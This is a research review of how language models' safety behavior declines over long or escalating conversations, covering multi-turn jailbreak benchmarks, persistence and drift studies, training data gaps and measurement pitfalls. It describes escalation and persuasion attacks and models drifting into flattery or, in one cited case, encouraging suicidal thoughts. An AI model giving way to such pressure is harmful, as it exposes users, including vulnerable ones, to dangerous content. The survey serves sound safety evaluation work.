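# Erosion of Safe Behavior in Long and Escalating Conversations

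## What it means for safe behavior to erode over a conversation

Erosion of safe behavior is a decline, within a single conversation, in how reliably a language model keeps to the limits its developer trained into it. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as instructions for building a weapon, and to take special care with others, such as a message from someone who mentions suicide. In the simplest case, a model refuses a request at turn 1 but grants it at turn 8, even though the request is just as harmful. A turn is one user message and the model's reply.

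One harmless example is a one-sided essay arguing that the Earth is flat, which leading assistants decline to write when a user simply asks for it. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who pressed for the essay with new arguments over five turns. A judge model then labeled the replies in place of a human rater. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 played both user and assistant, the assistant wrote the essay in all ten conversations. When xAI's Grok 4.20 played both, the assistant never wrote it. The results also depended strongly on the topic. Over nine pairings of models, essays denying the Holocaust appeared in one conversation out of 90, though some pairings produced none because the model playing the user would not argue the case. A conversation counted as a failure if any of the five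 replies contained the essay, even if the assistant took it back afterwards.

### How a chat model produces each reply

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time by predicting what comes next after the text it has received. It keeps no record of the chat in progress. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, the program running the chat sends all earlier user messages and model replies with every new request. OpenAI's developer documentation also describes its requests as "independent and stateless". Both companies can store the conversation on their own servers so developers don't have to resend it, but OpenAI still bills every earlier message as input at each turn.

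Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing attacks that unfold over several turns, put this into a formula:

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

Here $q_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the reply, $M$ is the model, and $H_{t-1}$ is the history of message-reply pairs from turn 1 to turn $t-1$. After each reply, the new pair joins the history and becomes part of the input for the next turn. In a real product, the input includes more. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), which describes the company's search chatbot, lists the user's message, recent history, standing instructions from Microsoft and the top search results.

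The model $M$ does not change during a conversation, so "erosion" refers to a change in its replies. If a model refuses at turn 1 and complies at turn 8, the cause must be the wording of the latest message, the history, or chance, since models usually pick among likely next tokens partly at random. At turn 1 the history is empty, so a direct request, which states the harmful aim openly in the first message, shows how the model behaves at a single point. By turn 8 the input also contains seven earlier user messages and the model's seven replies, any of which can affect the next reply.

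A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window (128,000 tokens for OpenAI's older GPT-4o). Text beyond the limit may get cut off, and Microsoft passed only the recent part of a Bing chat to the model. So a very long conversation can lose its beginning, perhaps including the message in which a user first mentioned being in trouble.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested how much conversation history alone can affect refusals by keeping the final request word for word the same in every condition. The 60 requests were mild, each asking for the model's opinion on which institution of a certain class deserved a certain criticism. Jordan presented each request alone and also after a more extreme version written so that models would refuse it. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when the request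 stood alone and 65.8% of the time after refusing the extreme version. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. When the earlier turn was instead an innocuous factual question that the model answered, compliance fell on all nine models tested, by between 3.7 and 34.5 percentage points.

A conversation's history can therefore make a model stricter as well as laxer. Jordan's questions all came from one template, and Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 sometimes refused, so we can't assume the effects would be the same size for dangerous requests. On refused requests from public benchmarks, no model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

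### Post-training, refusal and reward

After its first stage of training, a model only continues text. It has processed an enormous body of writing and can continue in the voice of almost any character. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: fine-tuning on curated conversations, which the model learns to imitate; reinforcement learning from human feedback; and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave.

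In training from human feedback, a rater compares two replies to the same message and marks the better one. A large collection of these marked pairs is called preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from this data to score any reply, and the developer then adjusts the assistant so that its replies get higher scores, called rewards. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to a working recipe for explosives, refusing earns more reward and becomes more likely.

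Safe behavior includes more than refusal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes models trained to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and steer the user towards help. With GPT-5, OpenAI added safe completions, a method that teaches the model to give a partial or general answer when full detail could be unsafe. OpenAI also runs classifiers, separate programs that block some replies after the model has written them. These are not part of $M$. Jordan logged such blocks separately from refusals, reasoning that no conversation turn can change them.

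Post-training gives a model a probabilistic tendency toward safe behavior, not a rule that it looks up. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, starting a new chat every time. Larsen varied the random seed and the "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance affects word choice. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial answer or compliance, and the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Even at a temperature of zero, where the output should barely vary, the label changed for 5 to 12% of requests, partly because of noise in the judging. Labels varied most for requests touching on copyright and hardly at all for requests about self-harm, which suggests that refusals are least stable where the line between acceptable and harmful is blurred.

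Training with rewards can also produce behavior nobody intended. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EUDAIMONIA* that users respond well to warmth, praise and feeling understood, so training on their preferences can push a model towards flattery and false intimacy. A model with these tendencies may reliably refuse a weapons request and still gradually go along with a lonely user's mistaken beliefs.

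### Escalation, persistence and drift

Discussions of failures in long chats often merge three situations that differ in what the user is doing.

In gradual escalation, the user seeks an answer that the model would refuse by asking for slightly more with each message. Any one message may look harmless, and Zhang and colleagues note that the early replies need not be harmful either, so the aim may become clear only after several turns. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in an answer a judge scores as harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that this rate depends heavily on how many retries the attacker gets and on which judge does the scoring. It indicates what a determined adversary can extract with a given amount of effort, but not how often ordinary chats go wrong. The evidence on escalation includes attack benchmarks and experiments in which a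 small concession makes a larger one more likely.

Persistence is more direct. The user openly repeats a request, with or without new arguments, until the model complies, as in the flat-earth essays. Part of the explanation may be luck. If a model grants some request 5% of the time and each attempt starts a fresh chat, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. But luck alone would leave the share of safe replies the same at every turn.

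Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that this share falls. They tested three open-weight models on two requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about weapon construction. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled each reply safe or unsafe. For the shorter conversations, they had both sides write two versions of every message and followed every branch, which gave 2,048 conversations per run, over ten runs. For the longer ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request. They count each message separately, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

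| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline starts at about the second reply and is steepest early on. Meanwhile, the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as increasingly safe, so harsher wording does not explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suspect the cause is the accumulated history, including the model's earlier concessions, which the model still receives as input. However, a message can pass the classifier and still pursue the harmful aim indirectly, and a classifier may judge a reply more harshly when the conversation around it looks hostile.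 The study tested only two requests with one judge, which is not enough to show how common the pattern is, and none of the three models is a leading commercial system.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) gives a quite different picture of persistence. It tested eight models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, by using simulated pressure to push them towards a particular answer up to three times. In 2,453 cases, a model held the pushed answer at the end. The model had given in after the first push in 84.0% of these cases, after the second in 9.3%, and after the third in 6.6%. This suggests that a model that resists the first push usually resists the later ones. Fallacious arguments and emotional appeals worked slightly less well than plain repetition.

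The two results conflict less than they seem to. Giving way on a puzzle or a personal choice is different from giving out dangerous information, and a test with three pushes can't show what happens after fifty. In both, the greatest loss also comes near the start. Still, the long decline in Salmani and Lewis's table needs to be replicated on current commercial models, with more requests and a second judge, before anyone treats it as a general rule about persistence.

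Safety drift is a decline in safe behavior that no user is trying to cause. Huang and colleagues looked for it in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They selected 229 chats of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rules but a later one broke a rule against behavior such as flattery, pretended emotion or failing to say that it is an AI. They then had 16 newer models answer the same user messages. Even xAI's Grok 4.7, which had the lowest violation rate, broke at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of its replies to opening messages in a separate set. Some of that gap arises because several replies offer more chances to break a rule than one. Because the researchers selected only chats in which ChatGPT had already broken a rule, the figures don't show how often drift occurs in general use.

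Lu and colleagues observed a more serious case with a simulated user in emotional distress. Over the conversation, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gradually drifted from its usual assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, though the user had not attempted an attack. Coding and how-to questions kept the models they studied in character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature drew them away. Evidence on drift therefore comes from real chat logs and simulated users who mean no harm, and attack success rates can't replace it.

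The borders are not always clear. A person in crisis may ask the same dangerous question repeatedly, which looks like persistence, without wanting to defeat a safeguard. The distinction still matters for what a developer should do, because a check for hostile intent may catch an escalating attacker but completely miss a chat that is drifting.

### When developers noticed

Microsoft saw this problem within days of opening its Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. The company suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the user's tone. In both explanations, the problem comes from the conversation history. Microsoft announced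 a cap of five turns per session in a second post under the same title, and by April it was calling the problem "conversational drift".

Microsoft's complaint was mostly about tone and usefulness. By August 2025 the concern was safety, and OpenAI acknowledged that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

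## Why training and testing on single messages miss the problem

A typical example in a safety dataset pairs a harmful request with a refusal labeled as the right reply, with no conversation before or after. Training on these examples gives a model a lot of practice with the first turn of a conversation but none with later turns. Many safety tests also cover a single exchange, in which the tester sends a request in a new chat and scores the reply.

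### What safety datasets contain

*CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares its dataset with eight well-known earlier ones. Six consist of single prompts, including BeaverTails, which is by far the largest with 333,963 entries. The other two, SaFeRDialogues and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contain dialogues and together have 46,842 entries, about 12% of the entries across all eight. Even in these two, the harmful question usually comes at the start of the dialogue, when the model has little or no history to read.

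Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open text datasets from June 2018 to December 2024. Of these, 88 use chat-style questions or instructions, 24 use multiple-choice questions and 9 use unfinished sentences for the model to complete. Most (112) are only for testing, and just six consist of good exchanges between users and models for use in training. Very few record people chatting naturally with a model. Röttger and colleagues also warn that the growing focus on deliberate attacks leaves out vulnerable users who mean no harm, the people most exposed to safety drift.

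Post-training data in general is more varied. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compared two open collections, Tulu and SmolTalk. In Tulu, 95.5% of the roughly 912,000 examples stop after one reply. Most of SmolTalk is multi-turn, and about 40% of its samples have three turns. But these collections mostly teach a model to be useful over several turns rather than to stay safe.

Large developers have also collected longer dialogues. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta deliberately gathered more multi-turn preference data as the project went on, and 623 of its roughly 2,000 adversarial test prompts were multi-turn. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's raters held dialogues averaging 3.8 turns and compared candidate replies at every turn. Meta then split each dialogue into separate examples, one per turn, with the conversation so far as input. The model therefore sees some history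 during training, but each label still applies to a single reply.

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected in 2022, shows the limits of that approach. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how paid participants held open-ended conversations in which they tried to make an assistant behave badly. At each turn the participant saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The preference data then treated the other reply as the better one. The core set had about 42,000 comparisons, roughly four per conversation.

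As a result, HH-RLHF does contain histories in which the assistant has already given way, but it lacks good examples of how to recover, because the better reply in each pair was only the less harmful of two attempts by the same kind of model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote that beyond the first turn their models "never learned what a *sophisticated* response to a harmful query might be like". A model could probably score very well just by recognizing harmful requests and flatly refusing them. Some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues advised others to have raters choose the best reply instead.

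### How a model can fit the data and still fail

When a model learns by imitation, training minimizes a loss of this form:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(H,\,q,\,r^*)\sim D}\big[\log P_M(r^* \mid H, q)\big]$$

$D$ is the dataset, $H$ the history, $q$ the latest user message and $r^*$ the reply to imitate. $P_M$ is the probability that the model gives that reply. If $H$ is empty in every example, the loss depends only on what the model does at turn 1. Two models can then reach the same loss, even the lowest possible loss, when one refuses at turn 8 and the other complies. A model's behavior after a long history then depends on how well its training generalizes to inputs it never saw.

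Suppose a user wants a dose of a prescription drug that the model would normally leave to a doctor. In the training data, such a request is explicit and fits in one message, but this user first asks how the drug works, and by turn 8 asks only what would change for a heavier person. That message looks harmless by itself, so a model that has learned to refuse by detecting dangerous wording in the latest message would not recognize the request. Yu and colleagues built their dataset around this weakness. The last question in each dialogue refers to something from an earlier turn without naming it.

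A long, friendly conversation may also make the model more likely to comply with the next request, even when it should refuse. Most of its replies so far have been ordinary and helpful, and any long conversations in its training data were probably ordinary ones in which the right next reply was also helpful.

Suppose the model gave a rough dosage range at turn 5. Single-message data contains no earlier replies, so the model has never practiced continuing from its own mistake. A rater who saw only the turn 5 reply might have found it acceptable, and a label on that reply wouldn't reflect how much easier it made the request at turn 8.

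At turn 8, the model should stop and perhaps correct what it said earlier, but examples of this are scarce. SaFeRDialogues, a dataset built for recovery from safety failures, has only 7,881 entries.

More multi-turn data would help only if it included the kinds of conversation in which models fail, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length and no dataset can cover more than a small fraction of them. Salmani and Lewis used two versions of every message and already had 2,048 conversations by the sixth reply, and ten versions would have given them 100 billion.

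*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) treats a conversation as a path through different states, where each turn can move the model closer to a safety failure. Several frontier models that looked robust on isolated requests failed quickly and repeatedly on structured multi-turn paths. The researchers designed those paths to probe the safety boundary, so the result shows that models can reach unsafe states, but not how often they do so with ordinary users.

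### Tests with the same gap

The most widely used safety tests have the same gap as the training data. HarmBench, a standard test of whether attacks can get past a model's refusals, covers 510 harmful behaviors. According to the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), HarmBench uses only single-turn interactions.

Models can score almost perfectly on isolated prompts. In *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), Meta's Llama 2 gave three harmful answers to 939 prompts. Yu and colleagues later tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on different prompts. A classifier judged 14.5% of its replies harmful when the question stood alone and 39.4% when it came at the end of a three-turn dialogue. Their prompts were evidently harder than those in *Do-Not-Answer*, so only the gap between those two percentages is evidence of the effect of conversation.

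AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It has more than 24,000 test prompts per language, covers twelve categories of hazard and grades systems from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons says this version supports only one human prompt and one reply, so it excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* also lists "the constraints of single-turn interactions" among the method's limitations.

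MLCommons has since released a draft jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much a system's safety drops under adversarial prompts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety performance dropped for every model tested this way, including several rated "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use. MLCommons describes the benchmark as using adversarial prompts, with or without an image, and is working on more languages and image generation, but it doesn't mention longer conversations.

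Other researchers have built multi-turn tests, several of them for models that read images as well as text. *DailySafe* (2026) has 195 cases of three or four user turns about everyday hazards in areas such as food safety. Reviewers kept a case only if judging the critical request required evidence from an earlier turn, so the test is small but directly covers what single prompts leave out.

Salmani and Lewis note that existing multi-turn benchmarks usually run for three to ten turns and use dialogues written in advance. None of these tests reaches turn 50. A scripted user also can't react to what the model says, so the tests can't show what happens when someone builds on a particular concession the model has made.

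Developers' private testing is harder to assess. Röttger and colleagues looked at the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Sixteen reported quantitative safety results, and eleven of those relied at least partly on undisclosed data. Regulation may not resolve this uncertainty either. Conley and Chang point out that the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, call for robustness or adversarial testing without specifying whether it should cover one turn or many.

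### Whether single messages are good enough

The higher cost of producing conversations is a weak defense of single-message data, at least for large developers. Yu and colleagues called it expensive to have GPT-4 expand 1,400 prompts into dialogues, but they paid only about $400, or 29 cents each. Meta was already paying people to hold multi-turn dialogues. Quality is a bigger obstacle. When Yu and colleagues checked 50 of their dialogues by hand, the final question in three of them no longer meant quite the same thing as the original.

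Another defense of single-message training and testing is that most real chats are short. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) offers a rough check from two sets of commercial chat logs. Of 1,749 usable conversations, 670 (38%) were in English and had more than one turn. The total share of multi-turn chats could be higher, since the rest may include some in other languages. These logs can't represent all chatbot use, but they suggest that single-turn chats may well be the majority.

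Even when most chats have a single turn, most replies can come after the first turn. If 38% of chats have several turns, and those average four turns each, then about 53% of all replies come after the first turn. Short chats can also cause trouble. *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models on images and text, found that for ten models, attacks succeeded markedly more often in a two-turn dialogue than with a single prompt.

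The strongest defense of single-message training is that refusal might generalize. A model that has properly learned not to help with something could recognize it at turn 8 without having trained on conversations that long. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model that reads images and text, by comparing versions trained with existing safety methods, all based on single-turn data. A judge model scored each reply for safety from -3 to 3.

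| Safety training of the 7B model | Single messages passed | Conversations passed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| TIS | 82.5% | 36.7% |
| SPA-VL | 77.1% | 37.3% |
| SaFeR-VLM | 74.5% | 55.2% |

The two columns use different prompts and different pass marks. A single reply had to score 3, while a conversation had to average at least 2.8 across its turns. Scores are whole numbers, so a conversation of about six turns could lose only one point in total and still pass. TIS got a perfect score on 82.5% of single messages. If each reply in a six-turn conversation had the same independent chance of a perfect score, at most 72% of conversations would pass. The actual figure was 36.7%, so the stricter rule explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. The rest could come from the conversation itself or from harder questions.

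The last column shows that all three methods made the model safer in conversations than it was without them, so some of the training carried over. But TIS, which did best on single messages, did worst of the three in conversation, so a developer choosing by the single-message score would have picked the wrong method. SaFeR-VLM did worst on single messages and best in conversation.

Hu and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison on the smaller 3B version. Without added training, it passed 12.6% of the conversations. Training on single-turn examples raised that to 21.8%, and training on multi-turn examples raised it to 41.6%. The multi-turn examples had an advantage because they came from the same pipeline as the test conversations. Still, it's hard to see why single-turn training would help so much less if refusal generalized fully from single messages to conversations.

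Older results are more mixed. Yu and colleagues found that moving a question into a dialogue raised the rate of harmful replies for three models and lowered it for two. For Meta's Llama 3, the rate fell from 34.9% to 11%, which they attribute partly to more refusals and partly to the extra context, which can make it easier for a model to avoid an unsafe reply. This fits Jordan's finding that conversation history can make a model stricter.

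Single-turn tests may also rank models correctly even when they understate the risk. In the real chats that Huang and colleagues used, models differed from one another in much the same way in longer conversations as in opening messages. The ranking is less dependable under deliberate pressure. Conley and Chang got a different ranking from multi-turn attacks than from single prompts, with some models doing worse over several turns and others doing better.

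## Measuring safety turn by turn, and what distorts the numbers

The four main designs for testing a whole conversation differ mostly in who writes the user's later messages and whose replies fill the history.

| Design | User's messages | Assistant's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted dialogue | Written in advance, the same for every model | The tested model's own, unless the script supplies both sides |
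| Simulated user | Written during the chat by a second model | The tested model's own |
| Replay | Taken from a finished conversation | Taken from the same conversation |
| Continuation after a clean start | Taken from logged chats whose first reply broke no rules | Taken from the same chats |

### Scripts and simulated users

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, used fixed scripts to test whether models keep withholding medication advice from someone who plans to treat a serious illness alone. A language model drafted 500 three-message scripts, and two physicians reviewed them. In the first message, the user describes a condition such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, announces a plan to self-treat and asks for a drug. The next two messages pursue the same aim in different words. Each of eight models answered every script, with its own earlier replies kept in the history, and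 a judge model labeled all 12,000 replies. A reply counted as unsafe if it named or confirmed a treatment, gave a dose or helped the user get the drug, even if it also included a warning. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third.

Every model received the same scripted user messages, which allows a fair comparison between models, but the results depend on the script's wording. Among conversations that began safely, the share that became unsafe at the second turn ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% across seven kinds of follow-up question.

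Later messages may also be harder to answer safely. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in their conversation scores both to length and to attacks that get stronger as the dialogue goes on. *SafeMT* found more harmful replies in its longer ready-made dialogues, which run to eight turns, but comparing different dialogues can't fully separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

Unlike a script, a simulated user can react to what the model says. *CompanionSafe* (2026) uses one to test chatbots that play companions. The model playing the user receives a persona, a scenario and a weakness to press on, while the tested model sees only its character description, the chat so far and a fixed cue to reply. The researchers generated 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), starting each dialogue from scratch. The seven-turn dialogues therefore don't extend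 the five-turn ones, and some of the difference between lengths is due to chance.

*Useless but Safe?* (2026) combines the two designs. Its researchers fixed the sequence of user moves, such as clarifying a harmless purpose, in advance and had Gemini 3 Flash word each message to fit the chat. They describe the conversations as 4 to 12 turns long, but 5,970 conversations contain 23,880 model replies, an average of four each. They evidently count each message as a turn, so a 12-turn chat in this paper is half as long as one where a turn is a message and its reply.

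It is harder to judge how closely a simulated user resembles a person. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) used the same simulator for every tested model and had five experts rate its realism. Editing the simulated messages to look more like human typing changed the rate of detected failures by 1.2 percentage points, within the margin of error.

How a simulated user behaves seems to matter more than how it types. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 practical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too alike in style and rarely frustrated, so assistants appeared more successful than they were with people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) was more favorable, concluding that simulators can be an effective and cheap substitute for people. Neither result settles whether simulators are reliable in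 safety tests, where an agreeable one could err in both directions. It might drop a harmful request sooner than a determined person would, but it might also go along with bad advice that a person would question.

An automated attacker can also drift from its goal in a long conversation or refuse to write attacks, and both faults make the tested model look safer than it is. For *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to play the attacker, because GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. In trial runs of 30 turns, the attacker gradually abandoned its goal after about turn 15 and copied the polite tone of the model it was testing, eventually thanking it for its insights. In the final experiment, the attacker still refused three times to write a message, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which therefore faced fewer attacks than the other models.

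Owiredu-Ashley found no gradual erosion in that experiment. Four of 15 attacks succeeded, three of them on the first message, and in the other conversations the models settled into refusal. But the experiment was too limited to rule out erosion, because it included only one conversation per model and objective, none longer than ten rounds, and used an attacker known to be unreliable.

### Replays and logged chats

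In a replay test, also called prefilling, the tester gives a model an existing conversation as if the model had written the assistant's side, then scores the model's next reply. Every model gets the same history, which can be real, very long and already badly off course. This makes replay a good way to find out whether a model would pull back from a conversation that has gone wrong.

However, a replay never feeds the tested model's own replies back to it. A model may reach turn 20 with a concession in its history that it would have refused to make at turn 3, while a worse model may inherit a cleaner history than it would have produced. So a replay measures how a model handles a given history, not how likely it is to produce that history. If each model instead continues from its own replies, the models face different histories. Jamil and Schmitt point out that their models entered the second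 turn with different first replies, and that giving all of them the same safe first reply would better isolate the effect of the follow-up.

To detect drift, the continuation method in EUDAIMONIA, by Huang and colleagues, replays real conversations one turn at a time. The researchers started with 55,207 WildChat conversations that had a clean opening reply. They used a series of increasingly capable judge models to search ChatGPT's later replies for broken rules, followed by a manual check, which left 229 conversations. Before each answer, the tested model read the real conversation up to that point, including ChatGPT's earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.6 judged each new reply, and a rule counted as broken if any reply in the conversation broke it.

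Starting from a clean first reply excludes chats that were bad from the outset, but ChatGPT wrote that reply, and a tested model might have broken the rule immediately. The search also stopped following a chat once a user message no longer counted as English small talk. Only 9.6% of second messages passed that filter, so the method provides little evidence about the fourth and fifth turns.

Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which models did read their own replies. Three older models answered 90 opening messages, and a simulated user continued each chat for three more turns. If a model's first reply had broken a particular rule, the model broke it again in 82.4% of cases. If the first reply was clean, a violation followed in 45.9% of cases. In that second group, the violation rate rose from 25.6% at turn 2 to 31.5% at turn 4, a small increase compared with the gap between the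 two groups.

### How many failures length alone produces

The arithmetic of repeated attempts in fresh chats also applies to the replies within one conversation. If each reply has the same independent chance $p$ of being unsafe, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in $T$ turns is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

With $p = 1\%$, this gives 9.6% for 10 turns and 39.5% for 50 turns. The share of failed conversations quadruples although the model is as safe at turn 50 as at turn 1. *TRACE* (2026) shows that even if turns aren't independent, the probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the probabilities at each turn, which is 50% for 50 turns.

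*CompanionSafe*, for example, gives each dialogue a single label. If the rate of unsafe dialogues is higher at seven turns than at one, the extra chances to fail explain at least part of the rise, and only an increase in $p$ counts as erosion.

In practice, failures at different turns are rarely independent. In Huang and colleagues' group with clean first replies, the violation rate was at least 25.6% at each of three turns. If the turns were independent, at least 58.8% of conversations would have contained a violation, but only 45.9% did. Some conversations evidently had repeated violations of the same rule while others had none, so assuming independence overstated how many would fail.

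Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, allows the risk to change over time. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to chats in which a user pushes back against a correct answer. The probability of getting through $T$ turns without a failure is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the chance of failing at turn $t$ if no earlier turn has failed. If $h_t$ equals $p$ at every turn, $1 - S(T)$ is the formula above. Across nine models and up to eight rounds of pushback, Li and colleagues found that the risk was not constant and that it jumped when one user message differed sharply from the one before. They measured wrong answers rather than unsafe ones.

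Jamil and Schmitt published counts for every sequence of labels, so $h_t$ can be calculated for safety. The table gives the share of conversations that failed at each turn among those that had not failed earlier.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Failed at any turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 26.4% | 53.8% | 16.5% | 71.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 21.6% | 3.6% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 43.8% | 8.4% | 58.8% |
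| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 88.9% | 65.9% | 97.2% |

The risk doubles at the second turn, which a constant $p$ can't explain, but the second message was also worded differently from the first. The risk then falls, partly because the conversations still clean at turn 3 come mostly from the more resistant models. Grok 4.3 and the two Claude models account for 61% of those conversations but only 37.5% of all conversations. The same sorting can happen within one model if it fails first on the scripts that are hardest for it, so a falling risk doesn't prove that a model became more careful.

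How risk changes over time varies between models in other kinds of tests too. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a simulated task in which a model had to keep waiting, minute by minute, instead of eating. GPT-4o-mini's risk of giving in stayed low and nearly flat, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first few minutes. Llama 3.1 8B's risk peaked early and rose again between minutes 14 and 19, so a ten-minute test would have missed the second rise.

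A conversation can also recover after an unsafe reply. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second turn in Jamil and Schmitt's test, 495 were safe again at the third. A score for the final reply alone would miss those failures, even though a later refusal does little to help a user who has already been told the dose. Hu and colleagues report whether any reply was unsafe, the worst score in the dialogue, whether the last turn failed, and the share of dialogues that reached turn 8 without a failure.

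### Testing the long decline against the baseline

Salmani and Lewis scored every reply separately, so their failure rates don't rise just because longer conversations contain more chances to fail. If the probability of an unsafe reply, $p$, had been constant, the safe-response rate would have stayed flat. Instead it fell from at least 85% at the first reply to at most 44% at the fifty-first.

A declining safety rate clearly fits the data better than a constant one, but the decline has two possible sources, because the rate at each turn includes conversations that have already failed. Conversations that have stayed safe may become more likely to fail as they go on, or failed conversations may stay failed. If models never recovered, the rate would fall even if the risk of a first failure were the same at every turn.

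A constant failure rate with no recovery can't fully explain Llama-3.2-3B's results on the weapons request. Its safe-response rate fell from 100% to 61% by the sixth reply, equivalent to losing 9.4% of the remaining safe conversations at each step. At that pace, with no recovery, fewer than 1% would still be safe at the fifty-first reply, but the actual figure was 44%. Either the risk of a first failure dropped a lot after the early turns or many conversations recovered. Safe-response rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, and Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations consider the time to the first unsafe reply and recovery after partial compliance.

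The simulated user's messages, meanwhile, grew safer. After 15 to 20 replies from the assistant, the classifier rated about half or more of the user's messages as safe for much of the remaining conversation. Owiredu-Ashley's polite attacker lost its goal at a similar length. If Salmani and Lewis's simulated user had also stopped pressing for harmful replies, the assistant's replies should have become harmless too, but they didn't.

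The high starting point is less certain than the decline. In the short runs, all 2,048 paths in a conversation tree start from the same two first replies, so ten trees per model and request contain only 20 first replies. A model that failed 5% of the time would still give 20 safe replies in a row about 36% of the time. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean the model never fails at the first turn.

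Each model also played the user against itself, so a more persuasive model faced a more persuasive user. The study therefore can't rank the three models, and Salmani and Lewis didn't set out to rank them.

### Turn and retry budgets

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker's budget matters by running five published multi-turn attack methods on 159 harmful behaviors from HarmBench. In one condition, each method used its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges. In the other, all five were limited to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not start over.

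Under the tighter limit, one method's success rate against GPT-4o dropped from 64.8% to 30.8%, while another's rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. Methods that relied on backtracking or restarting with a new approach lost the most, because their higher original scores partly reflected how long they had been allowed to search.

The right budget depends on the user being modeled, since a test with many restarts fits a determined attacker but not someone in a single long conversation. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in attack tests, adapts a statistical method that can predict the success rate over 1,000 attempts from about 100 samples. Testers can then estimate what a determined attacker could achieve without running every attempt, but readers still can't compare two studies' rates unless both state the number of attempts.

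### The choice of judge

Judges distort the results as much as budgets do. Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated the attacks against GPT-4o, counting a success only if three different judges agreed. One method's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, while another's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. The biggest drops were for methods whose own judges had been more permissive and gave only yes-or-no labels.

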